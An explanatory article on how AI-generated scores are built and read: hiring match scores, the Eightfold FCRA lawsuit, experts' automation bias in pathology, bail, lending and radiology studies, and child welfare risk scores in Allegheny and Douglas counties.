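ChatGPT's CVs scored higher than the applicants' own on both platforms, even though they left out the names of employers and universities. ChatGPT's CV for the technologist had "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where the degree should have been. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, at least for the technologist on Talenteria, where the lowest score for ChatGPT's CV was 1.1 points above the highest score for the applicant's own.

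In its reply to the researchers, Talenteria (2026) denied favoring AI-written CVs as such. It said that a CV tailored to a job description may look like a better match because it contains more of the same terms. The test can't separate these explanations because the CVs differed in both author and tailoring. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed a third CV, tailored to the listing by the applicant by hand.

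ChatGPT's CV should score higher if a match score measures how closely a CV resembles a job description. But if the score is meant to predict how well someone will do the job, a CV with a blank where the degree should be shouldn't outscore a real account of the same person's career.

### Possible meanings of a match score

A score for similarity compares the contents of two documents. JobShop's *Instructions for Use*, from another vendor, gives 75% of the final score to a skill match based on cosine similarity. In the plain version of that measure, the job and the applicant each become a list of numbers, with one place for every skill:

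$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{j} \cdot \mathbf{a}}{\lVert \mathbf{j} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert}$$

Suppose a job requires Python, SQL and project management, and an applicant lists the first two. With a 1 for each skill present and a 0 for each one missing, the similarity is $2 / (\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{2})$, or 0.82. If the applicant adds two skills that the job doesn't mention, it falls to $2 / (\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{4})$, or 0.58. The applicant can do everything they could do before. (JobShop also applies weights, so its own scores would differ.)

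People can validate a similarity score by reading a sample of CVs and checking whether the software found the right skills and matched them to the right requirements. JobShop reports about 94% accuracy at extracting information from its test CVs. That is useful evidence that the software can read CVs, but it doesn't show that high scorers make better employees.

PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* says that fixed rules calculate the company's match score, so the same matched skills always produce the same number. But a language model first matches the applicant's skills to the job's, and PageUp warns that such models can give variable results.

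A match score could instead predict what a recruiter would do. A developer would train a model on past applications and their results, then check its calibration on applications it hadn't seen. The score could pass this test even if past recruiters had preferred people from certain universities for no good reason and the model had learned to do the same. Once recruiters can see the score, they may follow it, and data from their new decisions would then make the score look more accurate than it is.

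Checking whether a match score predicts job performance requires evidence from after the hire, such as supervisors' ratings or how long people stay. This evidence takes a long time to collect, and it leaves out everyone the employer rejected. An employer can partly fix that gap by scoring all applicants for a few months but hiding the scores from recruiters, so that some people with low scores get hired and the employer can see how they do.

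In its reply, Talenteria describes a system that evaluates CVs against job-related criteria, and doesn't mention predicting performance. The score is therefore an AI judge's opinion of how well a CV meets a list of requirements. An employer who treats a 7 as a prediction that the candidate will do good work is making a further claim that would need its own evidence.

### Explanations that don't lead to the number

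Both platforms provided a written summary with each score. In one case, Manatal gave the technologist a score of 23%, with a summary that listed two required criteria as met, including a graduate degree, and noted a lack of experience in areas such as project management. Neither platform disclosed its weights or explained how it converted the written assessment into a score, so a recruiter couldn't recalculate the score as an outsider can with CVSS.

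The researchers then added a language requirement to the legal officer job on Manatal, which any of six languages, including English, would satisfy. The applicant's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. This may have a simple explanation. If the software took English for granted and gave the new criterion a quarter of the total weight, the result would be

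$$0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 100 = 70.$$

But that rule is a guess, and many others would also give 70. If the guess is right, adding a requirement that every applicant meets would make them all look better qualified, and some would cross a fixed threshold.

Talenteria at least gave a reason that someone could dispute when it rated answers to its disqualifying questions. The researchers asked which coding languages the applicant knew and entered Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. The applicant named Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL, along with an AI coding tool, and got one star out of four and the label "No match". The stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list. A recruiter could easily see that the second reason was bad. Talenteria replied that these questions are for strict requirements such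 as a license or permission to work in a country, though this wasn't on the setup page during the test.

The video interviews also produced an unexplained score. The applicants read scripted answers over 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The sessions varied more than the CVs did because the AI interviewer generated its own follow-up questions and sometimes repeated a question or stalled.

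Talenteria accepted that its scores may vary somewhat, but said that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. They do, and Privacy International didn't test any recruiters for comparison. But one of the best arguments for using a formula instead of a recruiter is that a formula gives identical files the same score, and Talenteria's software didn't. Privacy International adds that people can at least explain their reasoning, although someone asked to justify a first impression may invent a reason.

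Talenteria also said the results may be out of date. It had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to GPT-5 models, replaced broad criteria such as "skills" with requirements taken from each job description, and given recruiters a way to override the match score. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose their own model. Two applicants for the same job could therefore get scores from different versions. Manatal, which labeled its AI features as beta, did not reply to the researchers.

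Applicants usually learn even less than recruiters. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* that most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too vague to tell candidates how employers were processing their information.

### The claim against Eightfold

Two American job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in January 2026, seeking access to such scores under a 1970 law. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and did not get an interview.

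The complaint in *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc.* describes a "Match Score" that runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and ranks applicants by their "likelihood of success" on the job. With 11 possible values, the score looks less precise than Talenteria's, but its meaning is no clearer. The complaint quotes Eightfold describing it as a match between a candidate and a job's requirements. An Eightfold engineer wrote that the model learns from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs "with known outcomes". The company's marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of outcomes.

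If those are the outcomes the model predicts, "success" means a successful application, not success in the job. The software also compares applicants with high-performing employees, but that resemblance is an input to the prediction and doesn't make the result a forecast of job performance. The plaintiffs' lawyers selected these quotations, so the quotations may not fully show how the model works.

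The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers credit reports, but also reports on a person's character or personal characteristics that employers use in hiring. It applies to companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply such reports to others. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold is one of these companies and that its scores are part of such reports. If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission before getting a report and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to let applicants see their information and its sources, and would have to investigate anything they disputed.

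MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold filed a motion to dismiss in April, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use. Eightfold also denies compiling files on applicants from outside sources, but the plaintiffs say its privacy policy names LinkedIn and GitHub as sources. According to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026), the company says candidates can check their data and correct errors. The plaintiffs say applicants have no chance to do so.

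The plaintiffs cite 2024 guidance in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said the act can cover hiring scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question and that courts should not stretch an old law to cover these scores.

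The case is now in federal court, and Eightfold filed its latest known brief on July 9, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). On October 1, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as open, and no later ruling is known. Even a ruling for the plaintiffs at this stage would not show that their account is true, because a court deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are correct.

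### Correcting a judgment

A right to see and correct a report works best for facts, but one of Talenteria's summaries mixes facts and judgments. Alongside a match score of 7 out of 10, it lists the legal officer's relevant experience as less than three years, short of a seven-year threshold for a higher score, and cites a lack of depth in human rights and legal advocacy.

The applicant could use an employment record to correct the number of years, although someone would still have to decide which jobs were "relevant". The seven-year threshold is a rule, so the applicant could ask who set it and whether it appeared in the job listing. No document can prove "lacks depth" false, but the applicant could point to work the software had overlooked or ask a person to grade the CV by the same criteria. A different grade from that person would show that the judgment was contestable, but not necessarily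 that the first grade was a mistake.

Correcting an error in a CV may not show whether the error affected the score, if scores vary even when the CV stays the same. Suppose an applicant scores 5.8, corrects an error, and then scores 6.4. That difference is well within the range of scores Talenteria gave to copies of one unchanged CV. A fair check would require scoring both versions of the CV several times each with the original software version, which the vendor may have replaced by then.

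The FCRA lets a person add a short statement to their file if an investigation doesn't settle a dispute. This suits judgments better, because a later reader sees both the judgment and the objection. But the statement helps only if someone opens the file, and a recruiter who sorts applicants by score may never open it.

Even if applicants win the case, they might not be entitled to see the score on request. The act generally lets people see their files, but it exempts credit scores and other "risk scores or predictors", and a court could decide that a match score is one of these. Applicants might still see the score because the employer must separately give them a copy of the report before rejecting them. An applicant who sees only a 3.5 can say little except that it should be higher. If the report also shows that the software marked them down for moving from a manager's job to a junior one,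 they can explain that they were changing careers.

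## What experts do when AI shows them a number

A recruiter who opens an application may already have seen its match score. Employers, hospitals and courts often rely on a person in this position to catch the software's mistakes, so that person must be able to disagree with a number after seeing it. In experiments, experts sometimes give up a correct judgment because of a wrong number. They also ignore numbers that would have improved their decisions.

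### Bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it (an omission error). *Anchoring* is the pull of a number on a later estimate, and the number doesn't have to come from a machine or even be relevant. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

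Moving toward a machine's number can also be sensible. Suppose a pathologist and a program each estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells. Each is typically off by 14 points, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two estimates will typically be off by about 10 points, so the pathologist should move halfway to the program's estimate. If the program's typical error were half the pathologist's, the pathologist should move 80% of the way.

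An experiment has to show whether AI advice improves people's decisions, not only that it changes them. Researchers can compare how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment with how often good advice corrects a wrong one. They can also hide the advice in randomly chosen cases and check whether decisions are better when people see it.

### Pathologists and the 25% line

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted overturned judgments among pathology experts estimating tumor cell percentages. Pathologists usually make these estimates by eye because counting cells takes too long. The estimate helps decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs at least 25% tumor cells, and a sample with fewer can give a false negative.

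Twenty-eight people completed the experiment, including 25 pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images, this time with the AI's estimate, example images, and marks on the cells the AI had detected. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

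On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI.

| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.55 | 11.74 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.29 | 12.23 |

The results at the 25% line were less encouraging. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved their estimate across the line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, as automation bias. They note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

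AI advice can reduce experts' average error and still cause wrong decisions near a pass/fail threshold. If the true figure is 45% and the AI moves an expert's estimate from 60% to 50%, the error shrinks by 10 points, but the decision stays the same because both estimates are above the threshold. If the true figure is 22% and the AI moves the estimate from 24% to 26%, the error grows by only two points, but the estimate crosses the threshold and a sample that should fail passes.

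The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. When a correct expert saw a wrong AI estimate, the chance of giving in must have been higher. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. An expert who estimates 24% today could easily estimate 27% in two weeks, and the experiment had no second round without AI to measure how often that happens.

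### How far the experts moved

To measure reliance on the AI, Rosbach and colleagues compared each expert's first estimate $I$ and final estimate $F$ with the AI's estimate $A$:

$$\text{Reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

An older measure, the weight of advice, is $(F - I)/(A - I)$. The table compares the two measures for an expert whose initial estimate is 20% when the AI's estimate is 40%.

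| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The reliance formula always gives a value from 0 to 1, which makes averages easier to handle. But the expert in the last row moved away from the AI and still gets a positive reliance score.

The experts' average reliance on the AI's estimates was 0.51. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring. They also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 50% is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. By that standard, the experts' average reliance was close to reasonable, although they sometimes followed the AI when they shouldn't have.

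The weights may also exaggerate the AI's influence. The expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate are both imperfect readings of the same image, so both would help predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert never saw the AI's. If the two were equally accurate, with unrelated errors that were small compared with the differences between images, each would get a weight of nearly 0.5 without any influence. The smaller errors in the second round suggest that the AI did influence the experts, although practice may have helped too. Without a second unaided round, nobody can tell how much of the 0.44 reflects the AI's influence.

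Time pressure from a countdown raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. It didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, which happened 19 times in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied so much that a gap of this size between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

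More experienced people relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so the model predicts a difference of 0.18 between people with under five years and people with over 15. But only two participants were in the lowest group, and the model assumes that each step has the same effect. Experts who rely less on the AI are less exposed to its mistakes but also benefit less from its good advice, and these results don't show that experienced people were better at telling the two apart.

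### Whether exact numbers persuade

An estimate of 37.4% could persuade a pathologist because it came from a machine, because it is well above 25%, or because it looks exact. The best-known evidence that exactness itself persuades comes from experiments without AI. In *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014), participants read answers to factual questions, some precise, such as 2,611 miles, and others round, such as 2,600 miles. They thought the people who gave precise answers were more confident, although the two sets were equally accurate.

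In a second experiment, precise estimates from advisers influenced participants' estimates more than round ones did. Participants who received precise estimates also gave narrower ranges and were more likely to choose the precise adviser for later rounds. Trusting exact figures more is reasonable when people state them only after measuring carefully. The two experiments had only 187 and 163 participants, and neither involved experts using software.

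Research on prices offers related support, though it doesn't repeat those experiments. Janiszewski and Uy (2008) found that people adjusted less from a starting price of $4,988 than from one of $5,000. In 12,581 Florida home sales, houses with precise asking prices, such as $284,700, sold for closer to the asking price than houses listed at round figures. The sales data are weaker evidence of persuasion, because sellers who choose precise prices may have researched the market more.

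Exactness can also backfire with experts. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) found that more precise opening offers influenced experts more, but only up to a point. An experienced buyer might take a price of $978,781.63 as a sign that the seller doesn't know the market, though justifying the figure weakened this reaction. It isn't clear how this applies to AI scores. Users may know that software prints decimals automatically, in which case they would learn little about anyone's confidence from a match score of 7.23.

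Experiments with AI usually change more than the number of digits shown. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then also with probabilities for each possible diagnosis. Later stages added marks showing where a tumor might be. High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust but led them to rely too much on the AI, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them more cautious and slower.

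This is evidence that experts find a high number persuasive, but 95% and 55% mean different things about the patient, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of precision. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected comparisons between stages. To test precision alone, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to see the same AI estimate as either 37.4% or 37%. A third group without AI would show the effect of getting any advice at all.

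### People who discount confident AI

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that people often resist AI advice. In their experiment, 373 members of the public read short accounts of events such as car accidents and judged whether the writers were lying. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "truth"), and participants answered on the same scale. The verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

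When the AI called an account a lie, participants' answers were on average 19.4 points closer to the "truth" end than the AI's, but only 5.3 points closer to the "lie" end when it called an account true. The gap for accounts the AI called lies grew as its confidence rose.

Some of this is arithmetic, since a verdict of −45 leaves more room to move toward "truth" than a verdict of −5. A participant who answers −20 to a verdict of −45 has moved 25 points but still thinks the account is a lie, so moving away from a verdict doesn't always mean rejecting it. But when the AI's verdict was "truth", the average move didn't grow with the AI's confidence, so arithmetic can't explain everything. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest by default and are reluctant to accuse someone of lying because of the social consequences. Participants who thought they were better at the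 task than the AI also moved further from its verdicts.

Resisting the AI's advice made participants less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured how well each set of answers separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, but earlier research found that the public does little better than chance at spotting lies. So the participants probably benefited from the advice, but would have done better to follow it more closely.

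These participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and experts may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks from their own work, which included all four studies that found none.

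Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers had little reason to check the AI carefully. That is plausible, but their count of studies is rough. Their list of nine studies includes one twice, and the groups they divide it into add up to ten. Counting studies also ignores their size, and a small study of experts can easily miss an effect that happens in 7% of cases.

### A judge with and without risk scores

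A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk assessment tool's advice in real bail decisions. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-level scale. It also flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these results with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

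Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the assessment. They analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and describe the results as interim. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the assessment raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it probably influenced some decisions. But it didn't measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

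Measuring accuracy is hard because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but random selection makes a comparison possible. Suppose the judge sees the assessment for 1,000 randomly selected people and doesn't see it for another 1,000. In the group without the assessment, 600 people get a signature bond and aren't arrested again, compared with 580 in the group with it. Because the groups were chosen at random, each should have about the same number of people who wouldn't be arrested again on a signature bond, so the judge must have set unnecessary bail for about 20 more people after seeing the assessment. In the actual trial, neither unnecessary bail nor releases followed by a new arrest changed significantly.

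The judge had good reason not to follow the tool more often. Always following its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. The judge's decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. For lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. A judge, like a caseworker using a child welfare risk score, may also know things about a case that the tool leaves out.

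### Showing loan officers less

If experts give a good score too little weight, showing it to them in less detail can help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years of experience on average. The specialists reviewed real past loan applications and earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that was repaid on time or denied one that was not. An AI scored each application's chance of repayment from 0 to 100.

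| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The full AI score | 69.8% |
| Only whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Only whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Only whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and making the best use of the full AI score would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists missed most of this possible gain because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application.

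Suppose an applicant scores 58 but makes a poor impression on the specialist. A specialist who sees the 58 treats it as weak evidence and denies the loan. A specialist who sees only "above 50" may approve it, because that label also covers applicants who scored 70 or 95 and so sounds more favorable. For an applicant who scored 95, "above 50" is weaker evidence than the exact score, but fewer specialists would have denied that loan anyway.

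The cutoff between groups of scores has to be in the right place. If wrongly approving a loan is as bad as wrongly denying one, someone relying only on the AI should approve applicants who score above 50 and deny those who score below it. A "below 70" group puts an applicant with a 60, who should get the loan, together with one who has a 10.

Simplifying the loan score worked because it led the specialists to follow the AI more closely, which was an improvement. The AI had seen everything in the application that they had, and their own impressions added no useful information. The pathologists' AI, however, made substantial errors on about half the images, and a message saying only "above 25%" would have hidden that its estimate was 26%. The loan experiment also doesn't show that removing digits helps by itself, because "above 50" both removes detail and suggests a decision. A decision record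 can keep the full score even if the reviewer saw only the category, as long as it also stores what the reviewer saw.

### Judging before seeing the score

Another remedy is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied less on AI and made better decisions when they did this.

In a randomly chosen tenth of cases, Dreyfuss and Hoong showed specialists the AI's output before the application. They also varied whether specialists had to estimate the chance of repayment before seeing the second of the two. Neither change had a systematic effect on the specialists' decisions or final estimates, but the comparison groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

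Recording an expert's first judgment would help later readers even if it never changed a decision. Suppose a record shows an AI estimate of 31% tumor cells and a pathologist's final estimate of 30%. The pathologist may have reached 30% independently, or may have started at 20% and crossed the 25% line after seeing the AI's number. A reader can tell which happened only if the record includes the estimate the pathologist made before seeing the AI's.

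### Error rates beside radiology scores

Some AI tools in radiology score how likely an image is to show a disease. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores mean little without context. One mammography product scores images from 1 to 10, while another uses percentages. Software updates can change these scores, just as they can change the scores an AI judge gives. Even with the same product and version, one radiologist may think a 2 justifies a biopsy while another requires a 3.

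One proposal is to show two error rates with each score. The *false discovery rate* is the share of people with that score or higher who don't have the disease. The *false omission rate* is the share of people with a lower score who do. In the proposal's example, a breast cancer score of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. About 200 in 10,000 patients who score 0.2 or higher have cancer, compared with about 24 in 10,000 who score lower. A radiologist who sees only "0.2" might reasonably, but wrongly, read it as a 20% chance of cancer.

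The false discovery rate can also mislead, because it covers everyone who scored at least 0.2. Suppose 1,000 patients scored that high, and 20 of them have cancer. If 900 of them scored below 0.5 and only five of those 900 have cancer, the risk for a patient who scored exactly 0.2 is probably no more than about 0.6%, rather than the 2% for the whole group. Showing the cancer rate among patients with similar scores would answer the radiologist's question more directly.

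Hospitals would have to calculate the rates from their own past patients, since disease may be more or less common there than in the developer's data. This takes a lot of data when the disease is rare. If a hospital finds 24 cancers among 10,000 patients with lower scores, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.15% and 0.36%, so even "0.24%" looks more exact than it is.

Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that showing radiologists the rates would make them agree more and raise fewer false alarms. They suggest testing this by having radiologists read the same images with and without the rates, about a month apart. The ultrasound experiment is a reason to run that test before hospitals adopt the idea, because the clinicians there also received extra information about the AI's certainty and sometimes relied on it too much. A hospital that shows the rates would need to recalculate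 them after each software update, so each record would have to include the rates on the screen at the time. Otherwise, a later reader couldn't tell what the radiologist had been told a 0.2 meant.

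## Risk scores in child welfare screening

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child maltreatment to investigate. Alex Jutca, who leads analytics at the county's human services department, says in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare* that about 15,000 reports arrive each year and that staff investigate about half. State law requires an investigation for some kinds of alleged abuse. Since August 2016, a statistical model has helped staff decide on the rest, mostly reports of neglect, by giving each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The department's web page on the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described it as in use in October 2026.

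### How a probability becomes an 18

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the second version in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which the county introduced in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). They started with 451 facts about the child, the family, the alleged abuser and the report, many of them from child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records. A regression method kept 126 of these and gave each a weight, which the tool uses to calculate each child's probability of removal.

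The software then ranks the probabilities and divides the ranking into 20 equal groups. A child with a higher probability than 87% of the others falls in the 18th group and gets a score of 18. The report gets the highest score of any child in it.

Equal steps in rank can represent very unequal steps in risk. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a similar tool in Colorado, where a score of 1 meant less than a 0.5% chance of removal, a 15 meant 14%, and a 20 meant 48%. The first 14 steps add about 14 percentage points and the last five add 34. A child with a 10 therefore has less than a third of the risk of a child with a 20. The developers turned an amount of risk into an ordinal scale, which is the reverse of turning a recruiter's ordinal grades into amounts.

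The score can also set a default decision. These were the rules in April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024):

| Report | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Don't investigate |
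| Any other report | The score | None |

Supervisors can override the defaults and regularly do. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

In 2019, the low-risk protocol applied only if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. A report with a score of 12 about an eight-year-old had no default then, but by 2024 the default was not to investigate. A record that contains only the score and the decision doesn't show which rule applied.

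### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Researchers can check a prediction that a child will be removed from home against what happened, which nobody can do with a hiring score for "fit". But removal depends partly on the county's own decisions. It happens only if someone reports the family, caseworkers investigate, and a judge orders it. Undiscovered neglect looks like a good outcome in the data, and closer scrutiny of a family makes caseworkers more likely to find grounds for removal.

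The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again if staff didn't investigate. Screeners saw only the higher of the two scores, so in 2017 a score of 15 could reflect either a high risk of removal or a high chance of another report. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the second prediction partly because repeated reports may come from a custody dispute and partly because racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage.

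They also acknowledge that a removal score may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child. To check, they linked scores to records from the hospital that most children in the county use. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the county's own decisions.

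The researchers used cancer as a comparison because a score that identifies abuse shouldn't predict cancer. They found no clear link between the scores and cancer overall (a ratio of 1.23, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.61). But among children who weren't Black, the ratio for cancer was 1.68, not far below the 1.89 for injuries. The 1.68 is imprecise because cancer is rare in children, but it leaves open the possibility that the scores partly reflect poor health or frequent hospital use.

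Jutca defends using removal as a measure on the grounds that a judge has to approve it, but acknowledges that judges may be biased. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services is less careful in its public descriptions of the score. Its current page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The department previously called it a prediction of "future involvement in child welfare", which is closer to what the model estimates.

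### When the screen showed the wrong score

During the tool's first 17 months, a fault created an unplanned test of how staff respond to wrong scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could miss, for example, a family's earlier contact with child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as, or close to, the ones staff had seen. The study covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool was introduced, and excludes reports on which staff had no choice.

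At that time, a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory" label on the report, but staff could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. The tool changed which reports staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score qualified them for the label.

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
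|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

When the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff still investigated the highest-risk reports about as often as when the label appeared. They were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and clearly did so only in the top range. The extra investigations seem to have been well chosen. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

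These results make blind deference unlikely, but they don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. Staff had the details of the call and could look up the correct entries in the same county records. A screener who saw that there were five earlier reports and decided to investigate would produce this pattern without looking at the score. The study also can't rule out automation bias where the label appeared by mistake, because it had no similar reports without the label to show how many of the 57% would have been investigated anyway.

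The recalculated scores may also include facts that emerged after the decision, such as the identity of the abuser. If an investigation turned up those facts, the original score would look too low because staff had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the false zeros. They also point out that these screeners had learned to do the job without a score, and that people who start with one may behave differently.

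The county's 2024 review cites the study as evidence that staff use the tool without relying on it too much. But the review also cites interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it reached its results.

In another study the review cites, screeners rated each case from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for the severity of the threat, and the product of the two ratings formed a second score. Their decisions followed this second score more closely than the tool's score. The problem with multiplying the ratings is that a high risk of a mild threat and a low risk of a severe one both score 3.

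### Forty-one recorded meetings

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Sociological Science*, January 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing scores. The transcripts come from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams meet to decide which reports to investigate. Soon after introducing a tool similar to Allegheny's, the county videotaped 52 meetings. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. A random subset of the reports went to teams with access to the score, which they were supposed to open only after discussing the case and reaching a view.

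When a score matched their view, caseworkers said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. Nobody questioned a score they agreed with.

Middling scores frustrated caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, but caseworkers discussed only the 1-to-20 number, as did those in the county Grimon and Mills studied. In Douglas County, even a 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal, although a 12 may sound like a toss-up. Teams could have used the percentages to decide what level of risk justified a visit, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team do so.

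When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away. One team declined to investigate a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's problems "are from the past" and that the agency had already looked into them. Another caseworker, surprised by a score, said that "for the most part it doesn't change what I think". Caseworkers most often complained that the tool gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. Some of this was fair, because the tool used no information from the new report. Other explanations were mistaken, as when one caseworker attributed a low score to a family history that consisted of a single drunk-driving charge, even though the tool didn't use parents' criminal records.

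Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but took the uncertainty more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to alert the colleagues handling an earlier report about the same child.

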